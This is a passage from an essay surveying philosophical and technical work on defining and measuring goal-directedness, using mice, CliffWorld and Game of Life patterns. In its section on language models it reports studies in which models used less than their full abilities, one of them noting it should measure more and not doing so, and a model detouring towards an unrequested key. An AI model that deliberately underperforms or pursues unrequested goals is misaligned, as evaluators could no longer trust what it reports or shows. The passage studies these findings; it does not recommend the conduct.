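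Kenton and colleagues tried to give the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables a concrete meaning. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when each trial begins and ends, but a fox's life isn't divided into trials.

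The same problem arises with the word "policy". If a policy covers every possible history, as it did for the walker in the corridor, then the mouse's policy covers its whole life, including how it learns. Changing *q* then gives the mouse a different history to respond to without altering its policy. It alters only the rule that the mouse follows within a trial. So modellers can describe the mouse as adopting a new policy or as following its old one, depending on how long they take a trial to be.

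MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labels by using ordinary causal graphs and measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. They still see a use for Kenton and colleagues' experiments. A goal may predict behaviour well in one setting only because it happens to correlate with the system's true goal there. They suggest that changing the setting, as in the experiments with the mouse, may make it possible to tell the two goals apart.

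### One agent or two

Even the number of agents can depend on how much detail the graph contains. In reinforcement learning, for example, an *actor-critic* system has two parts. The critic predicts the reward that each possible action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic does best when its prediction for the chosen action matches the reward that follows.

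Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, each of which leads to either a good state or a bad state. The first action leads to the good state with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. The good state brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic scores the first action at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the second at 0.26, so the actor chooses the first.

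If the experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic swaps the scores, and the actor changes its choice. But if the experimenter also holds the scores fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action, because it responds to the scores and not to the actions' effects. In a graph that includes the scores, the procedure therefore finds two agents. The actor's utility depends on how high the score is, and the critic's depends on how accurate it is. Neither agent's utility is the reward.

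In a coarser graph with only the action, the state and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, though they did not prove that it is accurate. Some graphs are inaccurate. For example, a modeller who treats the critic as an agent but the actor as a mechanical part will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake because, in any ordinary sense, the system is trying to influence the reward.

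Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supplied the missing proof that the one-agent model of the actor and critic is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. They call a coarse model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if both predict the same results of interventions, once the interventions and results are translated from one set of variables to the other. Describing the actor and critic as two agents is therefore compatible with describing them as one.

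The requirement also excludes some ways of merging agents. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. Although they want the same thing, they may both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice, so the one-agent model gives wrong predictions. The model becomes valid if each player chooses as though moving first, expecting the other to respond sensibly. Whether the pair is one agent therefore depends on how the players reason, which isn't up to the observer. Kenton and colleagues' procedure fails in cases of this kind. When a human and a robot share a utility, it marks all their decisions as those of one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is an error.

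Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether one can treat countries as agents. A thousand citizens in five countries had different preferences about pollution, and each country set its level by some form of voting. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one for each country. They compared the model's predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

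| How each country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The top row is a check on the method, because under that system each country maximises its citizens' total utility and so is an agent by construction. The result for median voting is more informative, because treating countries as agents removed 89% of the error even though no national preference was built in. With a random dictator, treating countries as agents increased the error, though some of that error came from the lottery, whose outcome the model couldn't predict.

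### Agents that want nothing

The triviality objection also arises within this framework. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, like Ng and Russell's reward of zero, makes every variable count as an agent. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe and the lectern fail this condition.

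They prove that if none of the variables a modeller merges has a mechanism that responds to anything, the merged variable is at most a trivial agent. The proof assumes that the coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, that every coarse setting corresponds to some detailed setting, and that the coarse model keeps all the detail about the merged variable's direct causes. An observer then cannot make a heap of rocks count as a non-trivial agent by describing it as a whole.

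However, any response meets the condition, so a mouse that switched sides whenever the ice changed would still be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, whether or not switching helped it find the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' second test is stricter, because the mouse must also stop responding when its choice has no effects. But their graph doesn't show which way the mouse switches, so a mouse that always moves to the side with less chance of cheese produces the same arrows as one that always moves to the side with more.

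The arrows don't show how well the mouse adapts either. A single change of behaviour is enough for the experimenter to draw an arrow. A mouse that follows the cheese but never learns about the ice therefore gets the same label as a mouse that makes the better choice in all four rows of the table.

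## Can the degree of goal-directedness be measured objectively?

MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how much a goal helps to predict its behaviour, rather than labelling it an agent or not. To calculate the score, they must specify what behaviour the goal predicts. Since a system can pursue a goal without behaving in the best possible way, they consider every level of success it could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that attains it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, and how much better it does than a prediction that gives every action the same probability. This difference is the system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

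### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds a piece of cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square, and the mouse can see it. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

Many policies have an 80% success rate. A mouse could go to the cheese 80% of the time whichever side the cheese is on, or it could always go when the cheese is on the left and only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The second policy is less random because it includes a preference for the left that wanting cheese doesn't explain. An observer who chooses the most random policy assumes only that the mouse wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time.

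A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse then did. An observer who expects the mouse to go to the cheese 80% of the time scores, on average,

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

An observer who gives each side a probability of one half always scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The goal therefore improves the prediction by 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. No other assumed success rate improves it more. Expecting the mouse to go to the cheese 90% of the time improves the prediction by only 0.15 nats. If the mouse always went to the cheese, an observer could predict it perfectly and score 0, so its goal-directedness would be 0.69 nats.

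These numbers also measure evidence, which adds up over trials. Ten trials with the perfect mouse give 6.9 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it is seeking cheese rather than moving at random. Ten trials with the 80% mouse typically give odds of about 7 to 1. But this measure compares goal-seeking only with random movement, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared goals with device descriptions. A thermostat that always switched the heater correctly could therefore get the highest possible score, even though a simple rule predicts it just as well.

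### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

The score does not depend on the scale of the utility function. Counting the cheese as worth two points instead of one does not make the mouse more goal-directed, but the older method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted could score it as if it did. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, that method would predict the right move with probability 0.88 if success counts as +1 and failure as −1, and with probability 0.98 if they count as +2 and −2. In the new measure, changing the scale changes the number assigned to each level of success, but not the most random policy at that level.

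The proof also covers multiplying the utility function by a negative number, so a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also suggest a variant that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

They also proved that the score has fixed limits. It is zero for a system that acts completely at random, and it can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the unique best policy or the unique worst one. For ten moves with four options each, the maximum is 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats. A score of 5 would be about a third of that, but close to the maximum for four such moves, so raw scores can't be used to rank systems that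 face problems of different sizes.

Finally, a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. All its policies succeed equally, so the most random policy at that level of success chooses every action with equal probability. This is also the measure's baseline prediction.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right, with cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

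In one experiment, researchers made an optimal policy choose at random some of the time. It scored 2.4 nats for the true reward when it chose at random on one step in ten, and 0.2 when it did so on half its steps. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy. The scores were much higher, at 26.1 and 2.9, but also fell as the policy became more random. The gap between the two sets of scores may come from the kind of mistakes these policies made. A policy that is as random as its level of success allows makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but an agent that occasionally chooses at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else.

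In the other experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal was larger, covering up to four squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. However, the score rises slightly again at four squares. The scores in the last column stay level because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better. With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

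### Which variables?

Before calculating a score, an observer has to decide which variables the goal may concern. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for getting cheese but the maximum, 0.69, for being on the left. Two observers who measured these different goals would have no reason to disagree, and they would get the same score once they agreed on the variables, the options and the possible goals.

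The choice matters most when the observer lets the goal concern the system's own actions. Any system that never acts at random can then get the maximum score, because the observer can fit a utility function to its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal, so they think scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would reveal little.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the one variable that a system's goal concerns. The system will then get a low score however strongly it pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, so a low score means only that those variables provide little evidence.

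The measure doesn't separate ends from means, which Kenton and colleagues tried to do with their tests for terminal arrows. Suppose that once we know where the mouse and the cheese end up, knowing the mouse's earlier moves doesn't help us predict whether it eats. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as highly for those final positions as for eating. An observer can therefore detect a distant goal from its nearer effects, but a high score for reaching a square doesn't show that the mouse cares about the square for its own sake.

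Two policies that differ only in their first move may also get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment, where they face different choices. Nobody can calculate a score from recorded behaviour alone, because the calculation requires knowing what other policies would have achieved in the same environment.

### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their variations on the mouse example, they remove the cheese. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as trying to get the cheese. They infer that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

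The result about goals that a system can't affect answers this, because every mouse in a grid without cheese scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the *highest* score available there, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but a measure that gives everything zero is, if anything, too strict rather than too permissive. A mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid scores no higher than one that wanders about, and a man who dances to bring rain scores zero for wanting rain. An observer could learn more about the mouse by putting the cheese back, but there is no such test for the man.

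In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse scores zero for ending up in the black hole, because the proof of the zero-score result requires only that every policy succeed equally, as every policy does here. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the result applies here depends on how the modeller represents the situation. The wording of the result gives them some support, since it concerns goals that lie outside the causal influence of the system's decisions. A modeller who draws an arrow from the mouse's movement to its final position might therefore conclude that the result doesn't apply, but the arrow doesn't change the score.

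They also consider a stone that craves cheese, and accept that the result may already deal with it. But the stone raises a further difficulty, because its score depends on which options the modeller lists. If "stay" is the only option, the stone scores zero (ln 1) for any goal. If the options are "stay", "left" and "right", the stone always chooses "stay" and scores the maximum, ln 3 or about 1.1 nats, for the goal of remaining where it is. The measure therefore assumes that the modeller has already decided which options are really open to the stone.

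### How finely can we describe a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest case is a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece or any piece, it may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a system directed at one state of affairs from a system directed at the same state plus a further condition.

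Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish between two descriptions of a goal when they coincide in every trial. If the experimenter uses only cheddar, the perfect mouse scores 0.69 for getting cheese and 0.69 for getting cheddar. Offering it mozzarella would separate these two goals, but "cheese on a weekday" might still fit as well as "cheese". An experimenter can rule out any particular extra condition by varying it, but can't vary every possible condition.

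The results from CliffWorld support this objection. The policy for four goal squares was optimal for a reward that was the same for all four. That reward scored 18.9, but a utility function found by the search scored 35.4 because it fitted the squares the agent actually went to. An observer who chose the utility function with the highest score would have ascribed a narrower goal than the one that produced the policy.

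This objection bears mainly on *which* goal a system has. The agent in CliffWorld scored well above chance for both the wide goal and the narrow one, and a mouse that reliably goes to the cheddar is not moving at random under any of these descriptions. So the fact that goals can be described more or less finely casts more doubt on a measurement of how much the mouse wants cheddar in particular than on a finding that it is pursuing something on that side of the grid.

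Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If they compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, which depends on what the other guesses about it. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be hard to calculate without depending on the observer. An experimenter could hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings, though the score would then apply only to a mouse whose rival follows that policy.

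### Willingness and ability

A measure of goal-directedness should also distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out. The 80% mouse may want the cheese just as much as the perfect mouse but have poor eyesight. They accept that one existing method could, in theory, correct for this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

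GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A system that fully uses its ability scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a system that acts at random scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated the system's ability.

In one of the tasks Everitt and colleagues set, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two blocks chosen at random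 make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 centimetres and the model averaged 16.2, the model's score would be its gain over random choice divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and occasionally interrupted them with an excerpt from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

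Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a tower to order but no better than the others when building was part of a larger task, so their scores were lower.

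The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the task. This ranking also largely matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability. Conversation length did not fully explain the shortfall either, since Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time.

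The method depends on measuring ability separately from willingness, which is difficult because a model's score on a test of ability also depends on its willingness to do the test. If the model is as careless when measuring a single block as on a longer task, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and overestimate its willingness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in the number of measurements supports this assumption but doesn't show that the models did their best on the short tasks.

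The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that skips measurements may be pursuing brevity or speed very effectively. An observer who counted speed as part of the goal could give the same model a higher score. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to people and animals, who also weigh any explicit goal against others, such as saving energy.

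### Looking for goals inside a system

Some researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness from a system's internal workings. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. They generated some policies at random and calculated others that were optimal for randomly chosen rewards, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A policy's score is the probability the classifier gives that it was optimal for some reward, divided by the probability that it was generated at random. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 9. Policies with high scores tended to avoid staying in the same state and to keep more states within reach.

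Xu and Rivera also distinguished dense rewards, which a system can earn almost everywhere, from sparse ones, which it can earn in only a few places. Pursuing a sparse reward should require looking further ahead. For a similar contrast in language models, they further trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. The dense version of the training corrected the model's prediction of every token (a word or part of a word), while the sparse versions corrected its predictions of only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text.

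A classifier then learned to distinguish these versions by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. When Xu and Rivera tested it on models trained on a different set of problems, it correctly ranked the one-token version as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token version and the dense one. The way a model was trained therefore leaves detectable traces, but it is doubtful that these are traces of a goal. In a grid, a sparse reward may be many moves away, whereas a language model corrected on one token is still learning to predict the next token. The classifier may have detected only how much correction each model received.

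Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault, but they argue that a goal leaves no distinctive pattern in the weights because many different arrangements of weights can carry out the same task.

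This experiment shows much less than they suggest. A network that separates two clouds of points performs a task, but it hardly pursues a goal. The classifiers' failure also doesn't show that the weights lack the information. The weights fully determine what a network does, so someone with sample points from both tasks could run the network on each and see which it did better, unless the same dividing line happened to suit both. Moreover, Xu and Rivera used activations instead of raw weights, and a much larger network. The experiment's warning does apply to larger systems, though. Two of them may pursue the same goal in different ways, so a classifier trained on one may not work on the other.

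### A language model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and also searched for its beliefs. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids towards a goal square, with the whole grid in view. It always moved in a best direction on grids without obstacles, but did so only 66.6% of the time on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance.

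Arghal and colleagues also found signs that the model pursued something besides the goal they had given it. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one went past a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who scored the model only for reaching the square would count these detours as mistakes.

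Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about the grid by training a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The reconstruction identified up to about 76% of cells correctly and placed the model and its goal, on average, less than two cells from their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal but was mistaken about where things were.

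Some of that agreement would occur by chance. In open space, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to its goal, so even a wrong map will often make a wrong move look right. Across all the model's moves, slightly more were right on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%). The reconstructed maps fitted better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but every extra position gives a move another chance to count as right.

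They also tried to change the model's beliefs directly, by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. So although the model's activations contain a rough map, the model may not use the map in that form when it chooses where to go.

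## Does anything in the Game of Life avoid harm?

The Game of Life, the grid of cells in which Dennett set his chess player, is a good place to test the compression, robustness and causal replies on the same pattern, because an observer can follow every cause in it, which nobody can do in a language model.

The mathematician John Horton Conway invented the game. Each cell's neighbours are the eight cells around it. A cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. All the cells change at the same time.

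A *glider* is a pattern of five cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* is a pattern of seven cells that never changes if nothing touches it. Here a glider travelling down and to the right meets an eater:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
..#.....   .#......   ..#.....   ........   ........
#.#.....   ..##....   ...#....   ..#.....   ........
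.##.....   .###....   .#......   ........   ........
....##..   ...###..   .....#..   ....##..   ....##..
....#.#.   ....#.#.   ...##.#.   ....#.#.   ....#.#.
......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.
......##   ......##   ......##   ......##   ......##
```

At step 1, two new cells form a bridge between the patterns. Overcrowding then kills the cells around the bridge, including the eater's corner cell, but a new cell appears just below and to the left of that corner. This new cell and two of the eater's own cells give the missing corner the three neighbours it needs to come back at step 3. The last cell of the glider dies at step 4.

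### Dennett's avoiders

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett used such patterns to argue that determinism does not make everything inevitable. He defined determinism as the thesis that, at any instant, only one future is physically possible. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out Dennett's argument in steps. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms, so some things in those worlds are avoided. Whatever is avoided is avoidable, or "evitable", so not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable.

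Dennett meant the Game of Life to make his claim about avoiders plausible. People who design Life patterns want them to last, so they use parts that can eat an approaching pattern, deflect it, move out of its way or recover from a collision. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's description of the eater: "The eater then repairs itself. The prey usually cannot." Dennett also told Reason magazine that there is "lots of avoidance" in a deterministic world.

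Dennett has an imaginary critic, Conrad, raise the obvious objection that real avoidance turns something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen, and nothing in Life ever does that. Dennett replies that the same is true of someone who dodges a baseball. The ball was never really going to hit them, because seeing it made them duck, yet everyone says they avoided it.

That reply shows that people use the word "avoid" in deterministic cases, but a critic may still think the word describes the speaker's attitude and not the pattern. "The eater avoided destruction" and "the eater was still there afterwards" describe the same five pictures. Logos' *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a review of the book, accuses Dennett of merely adopting an intentional interpretation of "avoidance behavior". A writer in Scientific American likened the Game of Life to a Rorschach test onto which scholars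 project their biases.

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) offer an account of possibility that separates the two descriptions. On this account, whether something could have happened depends on what happens in worlds similar to the actual one, not only in worlds identical to it. Suppose the glider had started one cell higher, on the neighbouring diagonal path. Applying the rule cell by cell shows that the collision would then have wiped out both patterns within eight steps. So, in a definite sense, the eater could have been destroyed and was not.

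Steward objects that people who worry about determinism want to know instead what could have happened under exactly the same conditions, and under those conditions nothing else could have. She concludes that we can call what happens in Life avoidance, but only if we give up the idea that an avoided harm could have happened. She considers the choice "largely terminological".

If so, the observer chooses the word but not what happens on the two paths, and anyone who runs the rule will get the same results. We can't yet learn much about the eater from these results, because a pattern that a glider narrowly misses also survives, and would also have been hit in a similar world. The three replies concern what the eater itself contributes.

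### Three verdicts on the eater

For the compression reply, the device description is the rule and the starting pattern. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight. The four-by-four square that holds the eater takes 16 more. These 34 bits, along with the glider's position, are enough to predict the whole collision exactly.

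"It keeps its shape" is hardly shorter and predicts less. It is wrong about step 2, when the corner is missing, and completely wrong when the glider starts one cell higher up. But it does save calculation. Working out the four steps above takes 224 updates (56 cells, four times), whereas "its shape comes back after four steps" gives the result at once. So the eater's recovery is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But neither description mentions a goal, and adding that the eater *wants* to keep its shape would make the description longer without improving the prediction.

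To apply the robustness reply, we need to know which gliders the eater survives. That depends on the direction a glider comes from and the diagonal path it follows. The eater survives a glider on the path drawn above but is destroyed by one on the path next to it. Because the eater has no symmetry, the results for one direction don't carry over to the other three. A glider passes through four phases as it moves, but the eater stays unchanged until the glider reaches it, so a different phase only changes when the same collision happens. Phase could matter if another glider arrived before the eater had recovered.

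The eater may not really repair itself, because its recovery depended on a cell that the collision produced. If somebody switches off the same corner cell that it lost at step 2, but with no glider nearby, the damage spreads and after six steps nothing is left. Unlike the lectern, the eater does return to its shape after one kind of disturbance, but its basin of attraction is small and has odd gaps.

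The causal reply gives the clearest answer. Suppose that whenever the eater absorbs a glider, an experimenter sends another along the fatal path, then replaces the destroyed eater with an identical one. However many times this happens, the new eater will absorb the next glider exactly as before. Even an eater that survives can't learn, because at step 4 it is in the same state as at step 0 and so carries no trace of what happened. The eater's response therefore cannot change when the effects of that response change.

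The people who design Life patterns do adapt. Dennett quotes one who had no room for an ordinary eater and used two other small patterns instead. Under the causal definition, the designer and the eater together are an agent, but the eater alone is not, as with the thermostat and its designers. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), Dennett distinguishes causation from control, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. The eater causes the glider to disappear, but it doesn't control anything.

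### A pattern that senses and responds

Life also contains much more complex patterns, such as the logic gates that designers use to build computers. Book excerptise's *Freedom Evolves*, a page of notes on Dennett's book, mentions a pattern called Gemini that copies itself in 34 million steps and destroys the original. A designer could therefore build a guard for a delicate pattern, with sensors that detect approaching gliders and gates that block their paths.

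One such guard has ten sensors and sixteen ways of setting its gates. Its designer has worked out the best setting for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of signals and stored them in a table. Another guard has only two gates. It counts how often the protected pattern has been damaged with each gate closed and, after trying both, closes the one with the better record.

Listing the table guard's responses takes 4,096 bits, at four bits for each combination. An observer who already knows the layout of the paths and gates can replace nearly all of that list with "it protects the pattern in the middle". The table guard therefore does well on the compression test, like AlphaGo's trained network. The counting guard does not, because its rule, "close the gate with the better record", is about as short as any description of its goal.

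Suppose somebody rearranges the gates so that each blocks the path that another used to block. The table guard keeps choosing settings that no longer work. The counting guard makes some mistakes, but its counts change and it eventually switches gates. Only the counting guard's policy responds to the effects of its actions.

| Pattern | Does a goal shorten the description? | Does it survive disturbances? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? |
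|---|---|---|---|
| Eater | No | Gliders on some paths | No |
| Table guard | Yes, by thousands of bits | Gliders its sensors detect | No |
| Counting guard | Hardly | Gliders on the guarded paths, even after a change of gates | Yes |

So the compression and causal replies give different answers for both guards, and each guard passes the test that the other fails. Both replies describe the guards correctly, but they test different things. The compression test measures how complicated a policy has to be before a goal is the best summary of it, and the causal test checks whether the policy depends on its results. A simple learner can therefore pass the causal test, and a complicated reflex can pass the compression test.

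The robustness reply gives no reason to prefer one guard over the other. Both cope with the attacks they were built for, but a glider that gets past the sensors and hits a logic gate could wreck either of them. The large patterns may be more fragile than the eater in this respect, because they have many more parts that must keep working.

### Bayes' theorem and the purpose of a pattern

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) applied the intentional stance to every pattern in worlds such as Life. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one ought to satisfy preferences as far as possible. Oesterheld wanted to state it for a world that contains only physical structures, so he needed a way to say what a structure prefers.

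He treats a goal as a hypothesis that would explain why a structure is there. For a utility function *u* and a structure *s* that exists at a certain step, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would put that structure there. P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. If many other structures would serve a goal equally well, the chooser is less likely to pick this one, so the structure is weaker evidence for that goal.

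The eater fits in a four-by-four square, which can hold 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that the eater and three other patterns are equally good at removing gliders on a particular path, and that describing this goal takes 10 bits. A chooser with no preferences would pick among all the patterns at random.

| Goal | Weight of the goal | Chance of choosing the eater | Product |
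|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gliders on this path | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻² | 2⁻¹² |
| No preference | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁷ |
| Have exactly this pattern | 2⁻²¹ | 1 | 2⁻²¹ |

If these were the only candidates, the goal of removing gliders would have a probability of about 97%. The goal in the bottom row is fitted, and its long description lowers its probability. For a random pattern that served no simple goal, "no preference" would be the most probable candidate, and Oesterheld relies on this to keep meaningless structures from affecting his moral calculation.

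This gives the eater a goal, although it failed the causal test. It does so because Oesterheld deliberately equates a structure's goal with the goal of an entity that chose it. He is thus measuring what a designer could use the eater for. An eater that formed by accident from the debris of other patterns would get the same score, even though nobody chose it.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula's prior probabilities are ultimately subjective and that a structure's "true intentions" do not really exist, because there is nothing there but the structure. P(*s* | *u*) also depends on what rational choice is, which remains unsettled. Nobody can compute the result exactly, because it requires summing over all possible utility functions. McGregor and colleagues describe their work as part of an "as-if" approach, which studies what it means to treat a system as an agent without deciding whether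 it truly is one.

### Which cells are the eater?

Oesterheld's calculation covers every finite set of cells at every step, including half an eater or an eater plus some empty space, but the three replies start from an eater that somebody has already picked out. Picking it out is easy at step 0 but not at step 1, when the eater and the glider form one connected group of fourteen cells. At step 2, it is unclear whether the new cell below the missing corner belongs to the eater.

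*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) summarises two 2014 papers in which Randall Beer studied this problem. Beer drew on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living thing is a network of processes that keep producing one another. He looked for closed networks of this kind in three small Life patterns, including the glider, and used them to work out where each pattern ends and its surroundings begin. He then examined the glider's "cognitive domain", meaning the encounters it can go through and remain a glider. The glider has something like perception, because different surroundings affect it differently.

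Biehl regards Beer's work as a significant step towards defining agents in a world where the same law holds everywhere. But he notes that it does not define in general which patterns count as things, and that further decisions are needed when a pattern temporarily loses its closed organisation. Other methods have trouble with collisions too, because they pick out patterns separately at each step and someone then has to decide which patterns at successive steps are the same thing.

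Biehl solves this by looking for patterns that extend through time as well as space. He counts such a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To pass this test, the whole pattern must be more probable than the product of the probabilities of its parts, however it is divided. Suppose two cells are each on half the time and are always on together. Both are on with probability 1/2, while the product is only 1/4, so the pair passes. Adding an unrelated cell that is also on half the time makes the trio fail, because separating the new cell from the pair gives a product of 1/2 × 1/2, which equals the probability of the whole.

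This test identifies things regardless of whether they are useful to anyone, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. In a deterministic world such as Life, these depend on how likely each starting pattern is. The calculations are also infeasible for large systems, and Biehl's worked examples have only two variables, each with two values.

Biehl points out that soap bubbles also qualify as entities, so his entities are only candidates for agency. He takes an agent to be an entity that acts, perceives and pursues goals. His thesis formally defines entities, action and perception but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

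## Can agency depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact?

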